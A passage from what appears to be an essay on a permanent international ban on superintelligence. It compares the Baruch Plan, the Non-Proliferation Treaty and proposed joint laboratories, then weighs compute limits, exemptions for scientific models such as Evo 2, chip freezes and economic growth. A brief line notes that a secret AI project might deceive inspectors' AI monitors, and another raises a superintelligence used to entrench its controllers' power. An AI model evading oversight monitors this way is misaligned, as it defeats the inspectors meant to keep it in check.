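Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a modified version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the controls were working.

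The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own nuclear programme while the Americans still had bombs. Most UN members then sided with the United States, so Soviet leaders expected the authority to do the same, and without a veto they couldn't have stopped it from punishing them. They also objected to foreigners controlling part of their economy. They proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then agree on controls. The Americans wouldn't disarm before controls were agreed. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in 1945, so he might have rejected any version of the plan.

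A ban on superintelligence would be easier to negotiate in one respect, because nobody has built it yet, so no government would have to give up a finished weapon. But governments would still start from unequal positions. If they handed their best models and methods to an international laboratory, the leading country would lose its lead, and the others would have to trust a laboratory full of that country's scientists.

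### Five countries with permission

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 took the opposite approach and let the countries that had nuclear weapons keep them. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. In return, Article VI obliges members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

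None of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has disarmed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 now, but this reduction owes more to the end of the Cold War and to deals between Washington and Moscow than to Article VI of the treaty. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and China is enlarging its arsenal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that governments must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as start them, but it could not enforce this. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

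The exemption helped secure the support of the United States and the Soviet Union, which would hardly have backed a treaty that disarmed them. Without their support, far more countries might have built bombs. But the unequal treatment also gave India a reason to stay out, and Indian officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

An AI treaty that let existing developers keep what they had could also speed up the race during the negotiations, because governments that expected such a deal would want the best possible AI before the cut-off date. Stocks of existing models would be harder to reduce later than stocks of warheads, because inspectors can watch a country dismantle a missile but can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

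### One laboratory for the world

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis revived something like the 1946 plan. They proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member governments would prohibit everyone else from training systems with more than a set amount of compute. The consortium would focus on safety, keep its work highly secure, and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still develop less powerful AI for particular uses.

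*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and three co-authors published in 2024, is a later and more detailed version. It would prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years while governments built new institutions, including a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). A separate commission would set and enforce the rules, and a tribunal would settle disputes. This is better than having one body both build AI and judge whether its own work is safe, although the same few governments might dominate all three institutions.

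Supporters often compare a shared laboratory to CERN, the European physics centre near Geneva, which shows that governments can run an expensive laboratory together for decades. But CERN publishes its results and has no power to stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator. A MAGIC-style laboratory would keep secrets and have a legal monopoly, so it would be closer to the Manhattan Project with more governments in charge. Carlsmith is particularly worried about such plans because merging AI development into one project gives the same people control of both the technology and the decision to use it.

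A monopoly would also matter more than in 1946 if the laboratory succeeded. The 1946 authority would have produced fuel and research, but an obedient superintelligence might let whoever controlled the laboratory stay in power permanently. That could be the member governments acting together, or whichever government or group of employees seized it first. The 1946 report suggested spreading the work over several countries, but this would help less with software because a thief would need only one copy.

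The laboratory exists to build very advanced AI eventually, so none of this is indefinite relinquishment. Neither is a plan with a target date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, since its researchers think people can slow it down but can't prevent it for ever. Someone would still need permission to build it. Under a permanent ban, a laboratory could study only weaker systems, and governments would have to stop it from going further even when its own scientists said the next step was safe.

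### Dean Ball's objection

In October 2025 Dean Ball argued that a ban would create a monopoly even if nobody proposed one. He was responding to the conditional ban in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Ball was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

He explained his reasoning in a debate with Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute. Shapira published the debate as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said that to learn whether a superintelligence is safe, researchers have to build at least large parts of one and test it under tight restrictions, rather than speculate about it. Under a ban, he said, only a "specially sanctioned group" could do this, which would give that group a monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel". He thought this could be dangerous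 too.

According to thezvi, Ball said he would have kept silent if the statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he was worried by the condition that would let the ban end. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who supposed that the statement's drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. Thezvi doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. Still, Ball's logic is sound as far as it goes, because nobody would need permission to test a superintelligence if building one were banned forever.

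The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement as a declaration of values that people could turn into a policy later. He questioned Ball's assumptions about what that policy would look like, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Another critic pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Tegmark added that campaigners could reasonably demand a ban on child labour before anyone had legally defined "child" and "labour".

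Tegmark's most useful reply was to propose a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Companies would have to persuade independent experts that a system's benefits outweighed its harms, and the law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. Several companies could compete to meet the standard first, as drug companies do, so nobody would have a monopoly.

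This answers Ball well for ordinary AI, but the comparison with drug approval gets weaker as AI approaches superintelligence. Drug companies can make a new medicine and try it on a few volunteers before the FDA approves it, whereas building a superintelligence may already be dangerous. Tegmark also mentioned nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate before construction that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. That is a better model, but engineers can do this calculation only because they understand how reactors work. Nobody can reliably predict before training an AI what it will be able to do.

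Approving AI in small steps, as Carlsmith recommends, would reduce the problem, and several companies could each take the next step. But a regulator would eventually have to let somebody build the first system that might be a superintelligence. The regulator would probably choose very few builders, for the same reason it had banned the others.

Ball also told Tegmark that such a regulator would be hard to keep narrow, because AI can do so much. Industries that felt threatened by AI could use the approval process to block it, for example by demanding proof that a model wouldn't put anyone out of work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* describes his broader view that leaving AI decisions to a few officials makes policy brittle. He prefers to let American states experiment, and he points to the spread of independent organisations that check AI companies' work.

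Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. OpenAI would lose a great deal under a strict ban, but it would also be an obvious candidate to be the one permitted builder. Ball made the argument before he took the job, and it deserves an answer regardless of his employer.

### Judges without a side

Carlsmith agrees with Tegmark that approving AI within one country doesn't require a monopoly on it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and the FDA doesn't make drugs. An AI company could likewise submit its evidence of safety, including trade secrets, to officials who don't work for its competitors. They would approve or refuse, and the company would keep its secrets and its product. The officials could still abuse the power to refuse, but governments already have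 this power over many technologies.

Carlsmith sees nobody who could play this part between rival countries. Suppose the United States wanted approval for a more capable model and had to show an international panel how it worked. If some of the panel's experts were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, American officials would assume China would learn the methods at once. China would have the same worry about American experts. Leaks could also help any secret project that had hidden some chips from the inspectors, so each approval might shorten the time the ban could hold.

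Countries could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would then give away its lead as well as stop. They could also allow no exemptions. Carlsmith thinks AI-assisted checking or a more neutral set of judges might help, though neither exists yet. Experts from small countries might seem more neutral, but a great power could bribe or threaten them, and many people who understand the most advanced systems have worked for American or Chinese companies.

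The problem mostly disappears if one side enforces the ban on the other. Carlsmith cites a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei imagined a coalition of democracies using AI to gain military superiority, then offering to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei wasn't proposing a ban, but Carlsmith notes that such a coalition could impose one. It would never have to show its methods to its rivals. It would also have the most powerful AI and an army that used it, and it alone would decide when anyone else could catch up.

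### A council of two

Scher and colleagues address the lack of a neutral judge by giving the role to two rivals, the United States and China. Each could block any action by the treaty's Executive Council and veto decisions by the technical agency. The council would appoint the agency's director to four-year terms and could dismiss the director at any time. Council members would also pay the agency's regular budget.

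This arrangement avoids one of the Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan, because other countries could not outvote China. Scher and colleagues would let the council invite other countries to its discussions, and they expect governments to negotiate over who else gets a seat.

Every other country would have much less power. The American and Chinese inspectors who approve medium-sized training runs could stop a French hospital's project, but French inspectors would have no such power over American projects. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year, and it might eventually be able to switch chips off remotely if engineers build in a way to do so. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, might not sign. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

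The United States and China would therefore hold almost all the power to grant permission. They wouldn't have a right to build superintelligence, which makes the draft fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the most important respect. But the agency could exempt projects from the training limit, including for safety evaluations, and the draft sets no maximum size for these exemptions.

Either government could veto an exception that seemed to favour the other, so their mutual suspicion would be the main safeguard. That safeguard would fail if they became friendly enough to approve large "safety" projects for each other and refuse everyone else's, which would be the cartel that Ball described. Adding a third member with different interests would make this harder, and so would capping exceptions at a limit the council couldn't change by itself.

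The treaty's lighter checks on military data centres amount to another exemption. Scher and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that many of these sites have nothing to do with AI, but they admit that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if countries thought them unfair. It would also be the easiest exemption to misuse, because a government could hide a project by moving it to a military base.

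### What each kind of exemption would do

The table compares a ban without exemptions, a ban with one shared laboratory, and a ban that lets certain governments run their own exempt projects.

| | No exemptions | One shared laboratory | Separate national projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Nobody may have better AI than the law allows everyone | The laboratory's controllers gain a growing lead | A few governments gain a lead over all the others |
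| Safety research | Only on existing or weak systems | On advanced systems, with pooled staff | On advanced systems, mostly in secret |
| Stability | Any advanced project is a violation | Depends on members not seizing or copying the work | Hard to tell an exempt project from a race |

National projects would probably be the easiest to negotiate, since each powerful government would keep what it had. They are also the hardest to reconcile with a permanent ban, because several teams would be working close to the banned level of capability, each afraid that another would exceed it. If each exempt project independently had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years would be about 10% with one project and about 40% with five.

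A shared laboratory makes more sense for a temporary halt than for a permanent ban. It would let researchers study advanced systems, with fewer places to guard and less duplicated work. But governments would have to agree on who runs the laboratory before they knew how powerful it would become, and the country with the best AI would have the least reason to join.

A permanent ban is most consistent if it has no exemptions. Safety research matters less if nobody is ever going to build superintelligence, and inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether an advanced project was legal. But if somebody broke the ban, the rest of the world would have had little practice in controlling such systems.

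Under this version, the enforcer could still use AI, but only models that were legal for everyone. Existing systems can already read documents and search images, which covers much of an inspector's work. But a secret project with better methods might deceive the inspectors' AI, and officials would be under great pressure to create an exemption as soon as they suspected this.

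## What science, computing and growth would lose

A safe superintelligence might cure most diseases and solve scientific problems that have stayed open for centuries. A permanent ban deliberately gives up those benefits, and enforcing it could also take away things nobody meant to give up, such as faster computers and some brain research. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry and investors, but they hope its limits on research would do "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". That hope is reasonable for most scientific models, but much less so for computer chips.

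Some losses are hard to classify as deliberate or accidental. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). They include a claimed result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to prime numbers, and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and that the result is new.

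The model behind these manuscripts is a general-purpose system that almost certainly took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so it wouldn't exist if the treaty had been in force since 2025. Supporters of the treaty would say this loss is intended, because an AI that can do original mathematics may be close to one that can do AI research. A mathematician with no interest in superintelligence might still consider it a large loss, if the results hold up.

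### Scientific models and the two limits

The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24, unless its agency granted an exemption. Most scientific models are far smaller than the leading chatbots, but a few have passed the upper limit. One is Evo 2, a DNA model that Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* describes as the largest AI model for biology to date. It can write DNA sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome and predict whether a mutation is likely to cause disease.

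Researchers usually estimate a model's training compute with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

A token is a small piece of data, which for Evo 2 is one letter of DNA. *C3P* (2026), a study of how bacteria control their genes, uses this rule to compare genome models. The largest Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and processed 9.3 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. This matches the estimate in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues). The table shows how the treaty would treat this and other models if their developers retrained them without an exemption.

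| Model | What it does | Training FLOP | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | predicts the shapes of proteins | about 3 × 10^21 | free |
| Evo 2, smallest version | models DNA | 6.6 × 10^21 | free |
| GraphCast | forecasts weather | 0.9–2.1 × 10^22 | free or monitored |
| Evo 2, middle version | models DNA | 9.4 × 10^22 | monitored |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | models proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | monitored |
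| ESM3, largest version | models and designs proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | banned |
| Evo 2, largest version | models DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | banned |

The AlphaFold figure is an estimate based on the hardware used to train it. *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025) says that training took about ten days on Google's TPU v3 chips, and DeepMind used 64 of them. At full speed, the chips could have done about 7 × 10^21 operations in that time. At 40% of full speed, a typical rate, they would have done about 3 × 10^21. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* says Evo 2 used about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold, which would put AlphaFold at 1.5 × 10^22 operations, enough to require monitoring. The lower figure is more believable because the chips couldn't have done that many operations in ten days. A laboratory with 16 H100s, which the treaty leaves unmonitored, could repeat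 the training in about two days.

Google DeepMind trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 newer chips. If the chips ran at 40% of full speed, the training used just under the limit of 10^22 FLOP. At full speed, it used twice the limit. The developers would probably have asked for approval to be safe.

ESM3 exceeds the upper limit by only 7%. Brixi and colleagues list it with 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. Applying the rule to those figures gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half their published total. The estimate is low because the 771 billion figure counts only distinct tokens, which the model processed more than twice on average. A careless or dishonest applicant could make the same banned run look legal by leaving out the repetition.

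Outsiders would find it even harder to tell which side of a limit a model was on. Epoch AI's most confident estimates of training compute may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and its speculative ones by a factor of 31, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. The protein model xTrimoPGLM trained for about 150 days on 768 A100 chips. At full speed the chips could have done 3 × 10^24 operations, which would break the ban, but counting the model's actual operations gives a fifth of that. An inspector would need the code and training data, as well as a list of the chips.

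### How much the limits would cost scientists

Scientists could keep using Evo 2 and ESM3, but they would not get better successors. They could also adapt existing models, but only with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. That is enough to teach Evo 2 a good deal about a particular disease, but not to repeat the last stage of its original training, which took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP and enabled it to handle a million letters of DNA at once.

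It isn't clear how much a bigger successor to Evo 2 would help. Brixi and colleagues found that the largest Evo 2 was better than the middle version at some tasks, such as detecting damage to certain small RNA genes, but they ran many of their tests on the middle version. In *C3P*'s comparisons of genome models, PromoGen2 did about as well as the middle Evo 2 with a fortieth of its parameters. Doctors are also some way from relying on these models, as the title *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* suggests.

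The limits would matter more over time. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for leading protein language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year, and that used for specialised models such as AlphaFold about 2.2-fold. At those rates, a line of protein language models that had just begun to need approval would reach the ban in three and a half years, and a line of specialised models in six. Better methods could delay this. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that a small version of the protein model ESM2 took about a sixth of the training compute of the older ProtBERT, and attributes such savings to better data and training recipes. But some of those recipes might also improve chatbots, and the treaty's research rules could then forbid them.

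### Who would decide the exemptions

The treaty's agency could exempt safe projects from the upper limit and presume that smaller monitored runs in a safe field should go ahead. Its director would decide what counted as safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Researchers unsure whether their work was legal could ask the agency's research division for a ruling.

Suppose Arc Institute wants to train a successor to its DNA model, Evo 2, with 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could confirm that the new model is narrow by checking that its training set contained only DNA. They couldn't judge this from the training method, because Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter of DNA, much as a chatbot learns by predicting the next piece of text. The agency could also demand copies of the half-trained model for testing and pause the run if the model developed worrying abilities.

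The treaty could also rule out Evo 2's network design. The model used a new design called StripedHyena 2, which trained up to 1.3 times as fast as a highly optimised Transformer on sequences of 16,000 letters and up to three times as fast on sequences of a million. The treaty allows only listed techniques in any run above 10^22 FLOP, and officials would have good reason to keep this one off the list, because a design that handles long sequences efficiently might also make chatbots cheaper to train. If officials approved the project but insisted on a Transformer, the scientists would still get their model, but it might cost up to three times as much.

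Narrow models can be dangerous in other ways. The Evo 2 team kept viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data, so that the public model wouldn't help anyone design a pathogen, and warned that further training might undo this precaution. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 operations. xTrimoPGLM used six times that many, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. So an official would have to decide whether "safe" meant unlikely to become superintelligent, unlikely to help terrorists, or both.

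The hardest cases would be systems that are useful because they are general. A research assistant trained on genomes and scientific papers could suggest experiments as well as predict mutations, but it would also be a partly trained chatbot. A robot that could do any household chore would need to understand instructions and plan, while the treaty encourages only robots built for specific tasks. The agency could let such projects train in small stages and stop them if they got better at unrelated work, such as programming. This would catch some dangerous models early, but it would also stop some of the best scientific tools just as they became most useful.

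Officials would probably refuse permission too often, for the same reasons that review boards were cautious about vaccine trials. Requiring them to decide by a deadline and publish their reasons would help a little.

A ban could also restrict some research with little connection to computing. The treaty's drafters name connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells, as a field they might have to restrict if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. In 2024 scientists published a map of a fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and others use such maps to study vision and movement. Restricting this work could slow progress in treating brain diseases. A temporary halt might never require such restrictions, but the people enforcing a permanent ban would have to consider what could be built from a complete map of the human brain.

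### Counting chips and freezing them

Counting AI chips would be fairly cheap. Manufacturers already give them serial numbers, and the treaty would mainly add inspectors and paperwork. Buyers of phones and laptops would hardly notice.

Scientists who use supercomputers would notice the treaty more, because its definition of a cluster that needs monitoring includes every supercomputer. Inspectors could slow the connections between chips to prevent AI training, but many simulations of weather or colliding stars also need fast connections. Restricting the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses would be better, because most simulations need more precise numbers and could continue almost as before.

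Freezing chip technology would cause much larger losses. The treaty restricts research on better AI chips and on better ways to make them. AI chips are easy to tell apart from other chips because they have large amounts of special memory. But the same factories make the processors in phones, and smaller transistors improve both. If governments stopped research on smaller transistors, they would also hold back laptops, cars and medical scanners.

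Matthew Barnett's figures imply that the same money buys about 30% more computing each year. If that continued, a buyer in 20 years would get about 190 times as much as today (1.3^20), but under a complete freeze the buyer would get no more than today. If the yearly improvement were halved to 15%, the buyer would get about 16 times as much. These figures probably overstate the loss, because engineers are already finding it harder to make transistors smaller. A ban would also free engineers and factories for other work, and ordinary computer memory might get cheaper, since AI data centres pushed up its price in 2025.

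A government could freeze only AI chips and let consumer chips keep improving, which could work for a decade or so. But if gaming computers start with a tenth of an H100's capacity and improve 1.3-fold a year, each new one will reach the treaty's limit of 16 H100s after about 19 years. Governments would then have to register every gaming computer, raise the limit or stop consumer chips from improving. They could perhaps require manufacturers to leave out the circuits that AI uses most, but the graphics in games and films depend on very similar arithmetic. A permanent ban could therefore eventually prevent most progress in personal computing.

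Nobody can count the inventions that a freeze on chips would prevent. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, mentions Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. Between 1945 and 1980 it produced the transistor, the solar cell and information theory, the mathematics behind digital communication. After antitrust law broke up the company in 1982, its researchers scattered, and Heninger thinks some technologies may never have been invented as a result. Many of Bell Labs' greatest successes had uses well beyond telephones, and a modern chip laboratory might likewise discover things that have nothing to do with AI.

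### Whether growth would end

Slower progress differs from permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines maturity as economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. One form of permanent stagnation is a plateau, where progress levels off somewhat above today's level but far below maturity.

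A ban could make people much poorer than they would otherwise be and still not cause permanent stagnation. If it cut annual growth in living standards from 2% to 1.5%, people after a century would be 39% poorer than without the ban, but more than four times as rich as people today. The loss would count as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense only if it stopped humanity from ever reaching technological maturity.

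The economist Charles Jones describes how growth might stop in *The End of Economic Growth? Unintended Consequences of a Declining Population* (2022). In his model, living standards rise because people discover new ideas, and each discovery makes the next one harder. A growing population can supply enough extra researchers to compensate. If the population shrinks for ever, discoveries get rarer, and living standards approach a ceiling while the number of people falls towards zero. In a simple version of the model,

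highest living standard ÷ today's = (1 + b × growth rate today ÷ rate of population decline)^(1/b)

Here b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and his co-authors had earlier estimated it at about 3 for the American economy, which means that once productivity doubles, the same number of researchers produces only an eighth of the growth rate. If living standards now grow 2% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, living standards can never exceed about 1.9 times today's level (7^(1/3) ≈ 1.9).

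Advanced AI could prevent this by doing the research that missing people would have done. A ban would rule that out, though existing AI and approved narrow models would still make scientists more productive. If these tools made every researcher ten times as productive, the ceiling in the same example would rise from 1.9 to 3.9 times today's living standard, which is a large gain but still a ceiling.

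Jones's model gives more reason to worry about falling birth rates than about a ban. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would keep growing until the 2080s, and many talented people in poor countries don't yet have the chance to become researchers. Birth rates could also recover. Jones suggests that parents have too few children because they ignore how much everyone else would benefit from the ideas those children would discover, so governments could try paying people to have larger families. If birth rates did recover, people would keep discovering ideas without superintelligence. But a permanent ban would last long enough for falling birth rates to become a serious problem, and would rule out superintelligence as one of the most promising solutions.

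### What a sector's share leaves out

Heninger expects progress to continue in other industries, as it did after the United States stopped building nuclear plants. He compares AI enthusiasts in the San Francisco area to people in Detroit in 1950, who might have thought that progress depended on cars. He is most excited about nuclear fusion and space colonisation, and thinks the typical person will be much richer in 100 years even without human-level AI. He notes in a footnote that the information sector, including traditional media, makes up only 5.5% of US GDP.

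For small losses, that share is a fairly good guide. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, under certain assumptions,

percentage change in national output ≈ sector's share × percentage change in the sector's productivity

If a ban made the information sector 10% less productive than it would otherwise be, national output would therefore be about 0.55% lower. But the rule breaks down for large losses when customers have no good substitute. Electricity and other utilities make up less than 2% of American GDP, yet most of the economy would stop without them.

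The 5.5% also leaves out a lot of computing. Official statistics count chip-making as manufacturing, many programming firms as professional services, and a bank's own programmers as part of finance. A sector can also be much more important to growth than to current output. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2013 that information technology accounted for about half of the growth in American labour productivity between 1995 and 2004, and about two-fifths between 2004 and 2012.

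Those gains came from better chips, software and networks, and almost none from the kind of AI that the treaty would ban. So Heninger is probably right about a ban that stopped large training runs but let ordinary computing improve. Growth would be slower than it might have been, but most industries would carry on much as before. His argument is weaker if the ban also froze chips, because many other industries, including fusion and space flight, rely on better computers to design and test what they build.

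Even a century without better chips wouldn't be permanent stagnation if people could later lift the freeze and catch up. Their ability to catch up might depend on how many people were left. If the world's population peaked at 10.3 billion and then shrank by 1% a year, it would be about 1.4 billion 200 years after the peak, smaller than in 1900. Today's most advanced chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars each and need customers worldwide to cover that cost. A smaller, older society might vote to end the ban but no longer be able to afford such a factory.
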